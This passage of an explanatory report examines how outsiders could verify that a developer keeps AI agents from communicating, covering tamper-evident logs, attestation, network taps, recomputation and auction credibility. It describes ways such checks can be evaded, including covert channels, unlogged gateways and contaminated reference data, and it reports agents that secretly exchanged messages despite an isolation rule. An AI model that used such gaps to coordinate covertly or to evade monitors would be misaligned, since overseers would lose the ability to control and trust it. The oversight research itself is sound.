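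Major browsers reject a website certificate without evidence that it was logged, so an issuer gains little by keeping a certificate out of the logs. Agents' messages have no such check, because an agent will read a note in a shared folder whether or not anyone logged it. A developer could add a similar check by letting each sandbox receive data only through a gateway that logs it first. Outsiders would then have to confirm that the sandboxes can receive data no other way.

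### A valid log can be incomplete

If the logging software had never recorded entry 2 in the table above, the chain would have two entries and would still verify. This is the completeness problem, the difficulty of showing that a record contains everything that happened. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident logs of what agents do, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal.

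Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that better signatures can't show that a log is complete. In one possible history, an agent sends two permitted messages and its log records both. In another, the agent also sends a forbidden message that the log leaves out. The two logs are identical, so an auditor who reads only the log has to reach the same verdict in both cases, and "compliant" would be wrong in the second. To support a claim of compliance, she needs a record that the audited party doesn't write and that would show any violation.

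Zhao also argues that nobody can check a claim until it specifies the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them. "Our agents are isolated" specifies none of these. A checkable version might be "Under version 3 of our isolation policy, no agent in this test read anything another agent wrote in October, according to the access log kept by our storage supplier." The EU's AI Act doesn't require this much detail. Its Article 12 requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system, but doesn't specify which records settle a given claim.

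*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that incomplete logs are also a practical problem. The researchers tested harnesses, the programs that run an agent's tools and write its record. They gave one harness a hash chain and made it write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain verified all 28 records.

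They also found unintentional gaps, so a missing entry does not prove dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejected replies that contained several tool calls and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of its 28 records in one set of runs were missing tool calls.

Dai and colleagues' remedy is a second record, which a separate process writes outside the harness. It covers everything that passes between the harness and the model, every program that starts and every file that changes. They checked each record against the other. Using rules fixed before the runs, this method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. These results are strong, but the tasks lasted at most seven minutes and each run had one agent.

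The method assumes that whoever keeps the second record is honest. Dai and colleagues checked their record against the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and every copy matched. This check is less useful for a communication ban, because the model provider is often the developer whose ban is being verified. It works better when a separate operator runs the agents, because the operator then holds one record and the developer holds the other, and neither can falsify the account alone.

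### How hardware identifies software

Remote attestation addresses a different question, namely which software a machine has loaded. It usually works as follows:

1. As the machine starts, the processor hashes the software before running it and stores the hash where that software can't change it. This hash is the measurement.
2. An outsider sends the machine a new random number.
3. The processor signs the measurement and the random number with a secret key that should never leave the chip. A certificate from the manufacturer states that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
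4. The outsider checks the signature and the certificate, and compares the measurement with the one she expected. The random number shows her that the statement is not an old one.

A measurement is just a hash, so an outsider needs a way to learn which software it stands for. One way is a reproducible build, in which the developer publishes the source code with build instructions that produce exactly the same file every time. (Ordinary builds often don't, because they may insert details such as the date.) Anyone can then build the software, compute its expected measurement and compare it with the reported one. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to one company's version of this technology, lists a free tool for computing the expected value.

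If the hardware is sound, a match shows that a genuine chip loaded this software. The software may still contain mistakes, and the match doesn't cover anything outside the measurement. For example, if the list of permitted recipients is in an unmeasured settings file, the developer can change the list without changing the measurement.

Attestation also can't show that all traffic passes through the software it identifies. A developer with 1,000 sandboxes could connect 990 of them to an attested gateway and the other ten directly to each other. The gateway's signed statement would be the same as if all 1,000 used it. Attesting the sandboxes as well wouldn't show that the developer has no other machines. Outsiders would need separate evidence of that, such as traffic measurements taken outside the developer's machines.

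### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The best-known use of attestation for AI is Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for a phone. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises that nobody else, not even its own staff, can see a user's data. The company records the measurement of every production version of the software in a public, append-only log. A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers with a listed measurement can read it.

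Apple can't bypass this protection by using unlisted servers, because a user's phone won't send them a readable request. Someone relying on a communication ban can't do the same for other people's agents, because their messages don't start on her device. But she could protect her own agent if it needs confidential files. She could encrypt the files so that they open only in an attested sandbox whose software blocks messages to other agents.

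Apple also publishes the software itself, so researchers can compare it with the log. It publishes complete program files but only part of the source code, so researchers have to examine much of the software in compiled form, which is harder. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outsiders check the log's consistency and run a copy of the server software on a Mac.

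Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (July 2026) reported a serious flaw in the software that sets up the servers. Apple paid $150,000 for the finding. The flaw shows that attested software can be exactly what the company published and still not do what the company promised. It also shows the value of publication, since an outsider found the flaw with the tools that Apple provides.

### When the developer owns the hardware

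Apple's original system has a more basic weakness because Apple designs the chips, approves the software and runs the machines. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) points out that Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys", which limits what attestation can guarantee to users. Apple tries to compensate by photographing each server's components and having an outside observer monitor its hardware checks. It has also commissioned an independent audit of its controls over server setup. These measures are useful, but users then have to trust the observer and the auditor.

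Recent research has also weakened confidence in the hardware. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), two attacks disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, could extract secrets from protected processors, but only if the attacker had physical access to the machine. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), TEE.fail could obtain a key used to certify attestations on Intel's system. Someone with such a key may be able to make false attestations look genuine. The same paper reports its own attack, which used only software to extract a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors.

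*TEE Anchor* notes that machines in guarded data centers are better protected against physical attacks. This helps against thieves but not against a developer that breaks its own rule, because the developer already has access to any machines it owns. Evidence from hardware in someone else's data center is therefore stronger, since the developer would need the owner's help to attack the hardware physically.

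Apple has moved partly in this direction by extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centers, using Intel processors and NVIDIA chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that attestation of any component that could leak users' data depends on at least two independent vendors. Compromising one vendor would not be enough to break the chain of checks (InfoQ, 2026). Apple still decides which software its devices trust, however. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) reported in June that the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer.

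An AI developer could likewise use several vendors for a communication gateway. This would make it harder to break the ban secretly, since the developer would have to deceive or recruit more than one company.

### Updates, trade secrets and privacy

Every change to a program changes its measurement. AI developers update their agents' software often, so an outsider who had to approve each version would soon fall behind. Apple's devices accept any version listed in the public log, and researchers can inspect that version later. Apple promises to publish each version within 90 days of listing it, or sooner once relevant updates are available. A bad version could therefore run for up to 90 days before researchers could examine it, although the log would preserve evidence that it had existed.

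A developer can reduce the number of updates outsiders must check by putting the communication rule in a small gateway, separate from the model and the agents' tools. The gateway should rarely need to change, and outsiders would have much less code to read. The developer could also protect trade secrets by publishing the gateway and keeping the model private. If the gateway were secret too, an auditor could inspect it under a confidentiality agreement and publish the measurement of the version she approved, but everyone else would be relying on her judgment.

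Logs may contain personal data that the developer has to delete, which conflicts with keeping them complete. *aiAuthZ* handles this by erasing the encrypted contents of old entries but keeping their hashes, so auditors can still verify the chain. As with Codex's encrypted messages, an auditor could use such a log to check a total ban on communication, but not a rule about what messages may contain.

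A gateway that blocks every message doesn't need to store what it blocks, which helps protect privacy. Private Cloud Compute similarly protects privacy by leaving out general-purpose logging. But without a log, outsiders have no record to search if the attested software turns out to have a flaw.

### Proof before action

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose that an agent should have to prove that its actions are allowed, a check normally left to the gateway. The agent runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through tools that the Airlock controls. Before each tool call, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the call complies with an agreed contract. A small program checks the proof, and the Airlock runs the call only if the proof is correct.

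The main example is a travel-booking agent with a budget of 2,000 euros, including fees. If it has already spent 900 and wants to book a hotel that could cost up to 1,000, it can prove that 900 + 1,000 ≤ 2,000. If the hotel could cost 1,200, the statement is false and no proof exists, even if the agent is careless, hijacked or malicious.

The Airlock works out what the agent must prove from a model of each tool, which lists everything the tool might do. Let C(s) mean that the system obeys the contract when it is in state s. Leaving out some details, such as changes while the proof is being checked, the agent must show that

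C(s′) holds for every state s′ that the call could lead to,

starting from every rule-abiding state that fits what the agent can see. The last condition matters because the agent may not see everything. It can't justify a payment by assuming that a hidden fee is zero.

Ciliberto and colleagues apply the same method to messages. Their simple model of a sending tool records which document went to which recipient, and the contract lists the permitted pairs. The agent has to prove only that its pair of document and recipient is on the list. To ban communication, the parties could leave all other agents off the list. An ordinary gateway could check such a list without any proof, so the method adds little to a simple ban. It would be more useful for a complicated rule, such as one that depends on what the agent has already disclosed and what it can't see.

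The work so far is mostly theoretical. Ciliberto and colleagues wrote their definitions and proofs in Lean, the proof-checking language that DeepMind's agents used, and have published them along with the code. They leave practical evaluation to later work, including whether agents can find proofs quickly enough and at what cost. Their framework covers only one agent under one contract, so anyone applying it to communication between agents would have to extend it.

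The checked proofs establish that no agent can break the contract under stated assumptions, but not that a real system meets those assumptions. One assumption is that the models cover everything the tools can do. If the contract treats emails as messages but not hotel bookings, an agent could send one bit by choosing a 260-euro room or a 261-euro room, provided another agent can see the price. Either booking would come with a valid proof. Lampson's program that leaked data through its bill exploited the same kind of gap.

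Another assumption is that the agent has no way around the Airlock. The contract may allow a connection to the company that runs the model, so two agents in separate Airlocks could both be connected to the same company's servers. The parties also use remote attestation to check that they have the right Airlock software, so a successful attack on the hardware would undermine this check too.

A contract of this kind can forbid specific messages, but it can't express noninterference directly because each of its clauses describes a single run.

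### What developers offer now

No developer appears to offer attestation of a rule on communication between agents, though one might do so privately for a customer or regulator. Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the closest large-scale service, but Apple's promises concern users' data, not communication between agents.

Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks, the software that people use to run agents, and found none that keeps a record outsiders can check without trusting the framework itself. Three write their own append-only logs, and the other 13 have no append-only log. Language models did most of the examination by reading the source code. Two models from different companies agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts, and on the remaining framework one gave partial credit and the other gave none.

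The parts for a basic version already exist. A developer could publish the source code of a small gateway, run it on attested hardware in another company's data center and record each version in a public log. It could also configure every sandbox to refuse connections that don't go through the gateway, and attest the sandboxes as well. A customer could then confirm that the sandbox running her own agent follows the rule, but she couldn't tell from the attestations whether the developer was running other agents on undisclosed machines.

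## Can outsiders check the traffic without trusting the developer's computers?

Outsiders could in principle record everything that enters and leaves a developer's data center without trusting any computer inside it. But nobody has yet built the equipment, and two agents in the same data center can exchange messages that never leave the building.

Most research on such methods is about how states could check each other's compliance with a future agreement on AI. It covers ways to detect hidden training runs and stolen models but doesn't discuss bans on communication between agents, so any conclusions drawn from it about such bans are inferences.

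### A recorder on the outer link

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway device that would intercept traffic on every cable between a data center and the outside world. The device would sit just inside the point where the data center decrypts incoming traffic, so it would usually handle readable text. It would hash the contents of each group of packets and send only the hashes to the auditor, while the developer kept the text.

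Later, the auditor picks a hash at random, and the developer has to show what traffic produced it. Suppose the hash covers 150 packets of one token each, which carried a whole 120-token answer and the first 30 tokens of another. The developer sends both prompts and both answers to a secure facility, which reruns the model, rebuilds the 150 packets and hashes them. If the new hash matches the original, the developer has declared what went through the gateway.

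The auditor doesn't have to check every hash. If the developer misreports a fraction p of the records, the chance that k random checks find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. Checking a sample therefore works well against widespread misreporting but poorly against a single misreported message. If only one record in a million is false, the same 3,200 checks have about a 0.3% chance of finding it.

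The developer and the auditor don't have to trust the same processor. Passive splitters divide the light in the optical fibers, so each side gets its own copy of what the other side's equipment sends. The developer can confirm that the auditor receives correct hashes and nothing else. The gateway also removes some covert channels. Where a sender could hide a code in a packet field, the gateway overwrites the field with random numbers that both sides generate together. It releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries less information.

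Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or hashing many packets together, to stop the auditor from guessing short texts from their hashes.

The proposal's main assumption is that all traffic goes through the gateway. Someone has to inspect the building for other cables and radio signals, and the proposal does not cover that inspection. Storage looks affordable. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, a year of hashes would take up at most 200 petabytes and the developer's text about 1,260 petabytes. The hard drives for the text would cost roughly €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data center.

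The gateway is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software at about 39 megabits per second, but a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second. Other researchers have built packet-cleaning devices that run at that speed, and stock exchanges already use comparable taps to record trading. The designers estimate that a few engineers could build a small demonstration in a few months.

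### Messages that stay inside

A single gateway around OpenAI's agents, their tools and the service that hosted their message board would have recorded none of the messages the agents exchanged in July 2026, because those messages stayed inside it. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit: a tap on the outer link can stop the results of hidden computation from getting out but can't directly prevent the computation. They leave internal taps to a later paper.

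It would help if the gateway enclosed only the machines that run the model. When an agent uses a tool, the request leaves those machines and the result comes back as text. An ordinary message between agents would therefore cross the boundary twice, first when agent A asks a tool to write a file and again when agent B receives the file's contents. The developer would then be committed to a record of both events, though someone would still have to read the text to notice the message. Agents whose models share a chip could still affect each other's response times without anything crossing the boundary.

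Taps inside the data center are another option. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes taps that log a random sample of the data passing between server racks, servers or individual chips. A tap that logs 1% of the traffic would probably miss a single short message, but it would log about 700 of the 70,000 messages and files from July if they all passed it. It could not log a file that two sandboxes share on the same machine, because that exchange doesn't use a cable.

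Full coverage would also be expensive. Tapping all communication between chips would require manufacturers to redesign or modify networking hardware that is often proprietary or packaged with the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise checks might take one device per chip, or millions of devices. One per rack would be cheaper but less precise. In either case, the auditor can use the data only if the traffic is unencrypted or the developer shares the key.

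A developer could instead separate the agents physically, with a gateway around each group and no cable between their machines. Any message between groups would then have to pass two recorders, assuming the inspectors had found every other route. This seems practical for two agents that bargain for competing firms, but is much less practical for a test with tens of thousands of agents, each of which would need its own machines.

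A partial separation would let data flow in one direction only. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two declared groups of chips, where the first may send data to the second but not receive any from it. This setup would probably require custom networking equipment, and it is unclear how easily a developer could fake compliance. Agents running on the first group could send their results to agents on the second without learning anything from them.

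### Rerunning the model

Recomputation tests whether the developer has declared everything the model received. The auditor gives the same model the declared input and compares the new output with the declared one. Suppose an agent quickly solves a hard problem because another agent sent it the solution, and the developer leaves that message out of the record. Without the message, the rerun is unlikely to produce the same output. A match is evidence that the model received nothing undeclared, though a message the model ignored might not affect the output.

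Even when the outputs match, the declared input may contain a message from another agent. If agent B opens a shared file and the developer declares its contents, the rerun includes whatever agent A wrote there, and the outputs match. The July agents read the board through their tools, so recomputation from accurate transcripts would have shown no mismatch. Recomputation is still useful for checking a communication ban because it helps establish which inputs are genuine, and someone can then search those inputs for messages. However, it takes each tool's output as given and can't show that the machine really produced it.

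### Why honest reruns differ

Models usually choose each token partly at random. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so an auditor who knows the seed and the sampling method can reproduce them. Rounding is harder to reproduce. A computer that keeps three digits can get two different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. AI chips add numbers in different orders depending on how many requests they are processing, and a tiny difference in the result can change which token the model chooses.

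A model can produce different outputs from the same input even with random sampling turned off. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs.

Their own method measures how far a declared token is from the one the auditor would have chosen. The model gives each possible token i a score ℓᵢ. A common sampler adds a random number gᵢ, multiplied by a setting T called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total:

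zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ.

The auditor uses the same seed to compute these totals and then calculates

gap = z(her top token) − z(the declared token).

If the tokens agree, the gap is zero. Suppose her totals are 5.02 for "yes", 5.01 for "no" and 1.30 for "blue". A declared "no" leaves a gap of 0.01, which rounding could easily explain, but a declared "blue" leaves a suspicious gap of 3.72.

If a copy of the model wrote the answer again, one different token would change the text that followed. The auditor instead feeds the whole declared text into the model and checks each token against the text before it. This also takes less computing time than writing the answer again, because the model can process all the tokens at once. But it could make an undeclared message harder to find, because the message would show up mainly where the agent first used it. After that, the agent's own text would contain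 the information.

### Tolerances and error rates

In experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. To set a tolerance for the rest, they ran the model honestly on several hardware setups and averaged the gaps over many tokens. At false-alarm rates of up to 1%, their method needed a few hundred tokens to distinguish almost perfectly between honest runs and runs of a heavily compressed model. Detecting subtler changes took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

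Differences in hardware weakened the test. When the honest runs came from more than one type of chip, the standard score could not reliably detect the smallest changes to one of the three models, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. Matching the developer's setup fixed this. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up models.

They also did not test hidden messages. Their error rates are for changes that affect a whole run, such as a compressed model or a wrong seed. A short message might affect only a few tokens, and an average over thousands could hide it. They also tried scores that give more weight to rare, large gaps, and these scores would probably suit a communication ban better.

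Developers could reduce the need for a tolerance by making the arithmetic reproducible. The system in *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens in the ordinary way, checks them with a reproducible computation before the user sees them, and goes back to regenerate tokens if the results differ. A developer can limit this to certain tasks, such as audits. DeepSeek has published software that makes its V4 model's output reproducible, reportedly with little loss of speed.

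### Messages hidden in the tolerance

A dishonest server could use the tolerance to send information. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, studied a server that smuggles out a model by hiding it in ordinary answers. Rounding left the choice of token open about 2% of the time, and the server could signal through its choices at those points. For a model with 30 billion parameters, their checks limited the hidden information to under 0.5% of what the tokens could theoretically carry. (The false-positive rate is below 1% in the abstract but 0.01% in the list of contributions.)

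Cankaya and colleagues convert this limit to about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a 500-token answer could carry up to 50 hidden bits, more than enough for two sellers to coordinate a price.

The limit applies only if the server changes what the model would have written. If an agent puts a coded message in its answer, recomputing the answer correctly reproduces the message too. Recomputation is therefore more useful against a developer that tampers with its servers than against agents that disobey the ban.

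Rinberg and colleagues also assume that a secure log contains every input, output and seed, and that the attacker can't predict which entries the auditor will check. The gateway could help with the first assumption, because its hashes would show whether the developer had left out anything that crossed the outer link.

### Proofs that keep the model secret

Recomputation requires the model's weights (the numbers that define it), which companies like OpenAI keep secret for their main models. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer proves mathematically that a particular model turned a particular input into a particular output, and the auditor checks the proof without seeing the weights. As with recomputation, the declared input could still contain a message from another agent.

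These proofs are far too slow for routine use. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take about two months.

Sampling reduces the number of proofs needed. *IMMACULATE* (2026) gives the example of a server that cheats on 10% of requests and a test that catches only 1% of those cases. About 3,000 random audits would still catch the server with 95% probability. But as with the gateway's hashes, a developer that hid only a few messages would probably not be caught.

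### Guarantees built into the hardware

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that sits between the chip and everything else. This guarantee processor could sign claims about how the chip is used, or block uses that break a rule. Opening the enclosure would erase the processor's secret keys. The guarantee processors could also combine their records into a summary, such as the total computation used to train a model, without revealing the details.

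A guarantee processor might block connections to chips outside an approved group. That would not isolate agents that share a chip, or agents whose tools run on ordinary servers. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that a control on the network card could verify network communication directly, which is closer to what verifying a communication ban requires. However, it lists accurately recording data moving between chips as a research project.

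Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and to enforce only simpler rules. If the rule has to be simple, a ban on connections between certain groups of chips is a better candidate than a rule about what messages may contain.

### Measuring the current

An auditor may also want to know whether a chip is doing work that the developer hasn't declared. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip, recorded the current while the chip was idle or answering requests, and trained a detector to flag anything else. The detector found all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

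The detector depends on an uncontaminated reference recording. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches used to set the alarm threshold, the detector missed all the hidden training in one test and raised no alarm on permitted work. A developer that can influence the reference recording could therefore disable the detector without the auditor noticing.

The method probably wouldn't detect messages between agents. An agent that reads a message is doing the same kind of computation as one that answers a customer, so its electrical current should look normal. An undeclared agent would probably look normal too, unless the auditor also compared the total amount of work with the declared amount.

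### What is ready to use

Baker and colleagues combine many of these methods into six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in AI chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: national intelligence agencies, whistleblower programs, and interviews with staff. Their RAND working paper draws on 18 expert interviews and concludes that states could eventually make each layer work largely independently. However, many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested".

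| Method | What exists | What the auditor or a secure facility needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway on the outer link | A design and a software simulation | Hashes, plus the text behind the ones selected for checking |
| Internal network taps | Designs | A sample of internal traffic |
| Guarantee processors | Designs | Signed claims |
| Current sensors | A bench test on one chip | Current readings and a list of declared work |
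| Recomputation | Open-source software, tested on models with up to 30 billion parameters | Inputs, outputs, seeds and the model's weights |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Slow research software | Proofs, but not the weights |

Recomputation is the closest to practical use. Karvonen and colleagues have already used it to spot-check companies that serve a public model, with random sampling turned off. For secret models, Baker and colleagues suggest a small cluster that both sides secure. The auditor would supply and operate the computers, and the developer would control what information leaves the room. To check a communication ban, those computers would also have to process customers' conversations, so the arrangement would need to protect customers as well as the developer.

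The six-layer study is about projects that use thousands of chips for months. It accepts that external devices may miss a small share of undeclared work, which is reasonable when the concern is a huge training run. But a forbidden message can be a few bits long, so missing even a small share matters much more for a ban on communication.

The methods that rely on people need the least new technology. They work only if employees are willing to talk or can't lie convincingly, and nobody knows how reliable these methods would be. Some OpenAI staff knew about a message board weeks before the public did, so interviewing the right employee might have revealed the breach before any of the devices existed.

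## When does a developer have reason to keep a rule that nobody can fully observe?

A developer has reason to keep a rule that nobody can fully observe if it would gain nothing by secretly breaking the rule. A communication ban rarely meets this condition, because the developer gains trust by announcing the ban but gives up useful work for as long as it keeps the ban.

Suppose customers will pay 10 extra for agents that can't talk to one another, and isolating the agents costs the developer 4 in lost work. A developer that announces the ban and keeps it gains 6 compared with having no ban. Once customers have paid, it can raise that gain to 10 by secretly letting the agents talk. But customers who expect this won't pay the extra 10, so the developer gains nothing and would be better off if it couldn't break its own rule.

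Economists call this problem time inconsistency, and Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made it famous in 1977. One of their examples is a government that wants nobody to build on a flood plain and says it won't pay for flood defenses there. People build anyway, because they expect the government to pay once there are houses to protect. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, credit Thomas Schelling with showing that people can gain by limiting their own options, and add that the limit helps only if others believe in it.

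### A pledge that Anthropic revised

Sometimes a developer relaxes a rule openly. Anthropic had pledged to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. In February 2026 it changed this policy and said it would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

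The company's main reason was competition. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's argument that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member contrasted the new, more flexible policy with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering toward them, which works only because the ropes hold when he wants to get free.

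The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance. He also argues that people had relied on the old promises, and that breaking them made later trust and coordination harder. He is probably right on both counts.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety measures could keep up. Pausing releases is different from pausing training, but it shows that a company may hold back without a binding pledge, though outsiders couldn't have counted on it. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks depend partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

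Anthropic published the February revision. It also keeps a public archive, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), of safety goals it has completed or meaningfully changed. A developer that secretly let its isolated agents talk would leave no such public record. Economists have studied this kind of secret rule-breaking most closely in auctions.

### An auctioneer on the telephone

Auction theory usually assumes that the auctioneer follows the announced rules even after she has seen the bids. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, drop this assumption and ask which rules she would want to follow anyway.

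In the model, the auctioneer telephones the bidders one at a time. At each step she can call a bidder, give him a message and a list of permitted replies, and hear his answer. Or she can end the auction by choosing a winner and the payments. The rules specify whom she should call, what she should say, and how the replies determine the outcome. Each bidder knows only what he and the auctioneer said to each other, whether he won, and how much he paid.

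Suppose she announces a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. One bidder offers $100 and the other offers $60, so the price should be $60. The auctioneer tells the winner that the second bid was $95 and charges him that. She gains $35, and neither bidder can tell:

- The winner bid $100 and paid $95, which is what would have happened if the other bidder had offered $95.
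- The loser bid $60, lost and paid nothing, which is what should have happened.

Akbarpour and Li call a deviation like this safe, because everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation. To state this exactly, let θᵢ be the private information of bidder i (here, the most he would pay) and θ₋ᵢ the private information of everyone else. Let oᵢ(S, θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) be everything bidder i observes when the auctioneer follows strategy S and the bidders behave as expected. If S is the announced rule, another strategy S′ is safe if, for every bidder i and every θᵢ and θ₋ᵢ, there is some possible θ′₋ᵢ such that

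oᵢ(S′, θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) = oᵢ(S, θᵢ, θ′₋ᵢ).

The innocent explanations don't have to be consistent with each other. The winner can believe the loser bid $95 while the loser knows it bid $60.

A rule is credible if the auctioneer's expected payoff from following it is at least as high as from any safe deviation, meaning one that no single bidder could notice. The definition assumes that she will cheat whenever a safe deviation would raise her expected payoff, so even a dishonest auctioneer would follow a credible rule.

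Real auctioneers have given in to this temptation. Akbarpour and Li quote one in Connecticut who ran second-price auctions and received high bids by mail from an elderly man who trusted him. He charged the man his full bid for each item, even when the next-highest bid was much lower.

Safe deviations, meaning those the participants can't detect, can also begin before the outcome is decided. An intermediary who passes a seller's asking price to a buyer for a 10% commission can quote the buyer a higher price and keep the difference, and both sides will think she followed the rules. A developer that carries messages between two companies' agents could alter them in a similar way.

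### Two of three properties

An auctioneer might want an auction to have three properties. It should be static, meaning that each bidder acts only once, without knowing what the others did. It should be strategy-proof, so that each bidder does best by acting on his true value whatever the others do. And it should be credible. Akbarpour and Li prove that no revenue-maximizing auction has all three, under assumptions given below. Any two of the properties lead to one of the standard formats:

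| Format | Static | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price: sealed bids, and the winner pays his own bid | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price: sealed bids, and the winner pays the second-highest bid | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending: the price rises until one bidder is left | No | Yes | Yes |

The first-price auction is credible because the winner knows what he should pay. If he bid $100, the auctioneer can't justify charging him $101 by lying about the other bids. However, bidders have to guess how far below their true value to bid.

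In an ascending auction, the auctioneer could pretend that a second bidder is still competing after that bidder drops out at $60. But she doesn't know that the remaining bidder would go as high as $100, so each time she raises the price, he might quit and leave her with no sale. Akbarpour and Li show that this gamble doesn't increase her average revenue if she has set the best minimum price. In the second-price auction, she has already seen the $100 bid, so she can cheat without risk.

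The proof assumes that the auctioneer wants revenue, that only the winner pays, and that the bidders' values are independent and come from the same known distribution, which has to meet a technical condition called regularity. If losers may also have to pay, more sealed-bid formats become credible. But even an ascending auction can lose its credibility if the official minimum price is too low, because the auctioneer then gains by inventing bids until the price reaches the level she wanted. A rule is therefore easier to believe if it is close to what its maker would choose anyway.

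### Sealing the bids with cryptography

*Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) offers a way around the trilemma using cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. A bidder publishes a string that reveals nothing about his bid, and can later open it to show that bid but no other.

Their auction starts with every bidder sending the auctioneer a commitment, which she forwards to all the others. The bidders then open their commitments, and she forwards the opened bids. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid (or the minimum price, if that is higher). Because the winner sees all the opened bids, the auctioneer can no longer invent a bid at the end.

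But she can invent bidders at the start. Suppose she commits to fake bids of $65, $75, $85, $95 and $105. When the real bids turn out to be $100 and $60, she opens the first four fakes and leaves the $105 envelope closed. If the rules treat a closed envelope as a bid of zero, the winner pays $95 instead of $60, and she again gains $35.

Ferreira and Weinberg therefore fine any bidder who doesn't open a commitment, and give the money to the winner. In the example, a fine of $40 would turn the seller's $35 gain into a $5 loss. If she leaves no envelope closed, she gains nothing on average, because an opened fake bid works like a minimum price and can lose her the sale.

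Even when cryptography stops the auctioneer from changing a commitment, she can make too many commitments and reveal only the convenient ones. A large enough fine can always deter this if very high values are rare enough (technically, if the distribution has a monotone hazard rate). For a somewhat wider class of distributions, a fine can make the possible gain from cheating arbitrarily small. For regular distributions in general, a fine may fail, even with a single buyer.

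A developer could similarly give an auditor hashes of several versions of a log and later produce the version that looks best. An auditor should therefore accept only one hash for each period and treat a log that the developer won't produce as a breach.

### When the rule depends on a secret

*Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that the first-price auction can also lose its credibility. In its model, the seller has a private cost, such as the value of keeping the item, so the best minimum price depends on something only she knows.

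In their example, each of two bidders values the item at 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the seller's cost is 0 or 0.7. If her cost is 0, the rules set a minimum price of 1, and a bidder who values the item at 2 bids 5/3. If her cost is 0.7, the minimum is 2.

Suppose her cost is 0. She tells the first bidder that the minimum is 1, and he bids 5/3. If she follows the rules, she will receive 5/3 whatever the second bidder does. But she can tell the second bidder that the minimum is 2. Half the time he will pay it, and otherwise she can still sell to the first bidder, so on average she receives

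½ × 2 + ½ × 5/3 ≈ 1.83,

compared with about 1.67 for following the rules. The second bidder suspects nothing, because a seller with a cost of 0.7 would have told him the same thing. Bidders who expect this trick will bid less from the start, so a seller who can't commit to the rules ends up worse off.

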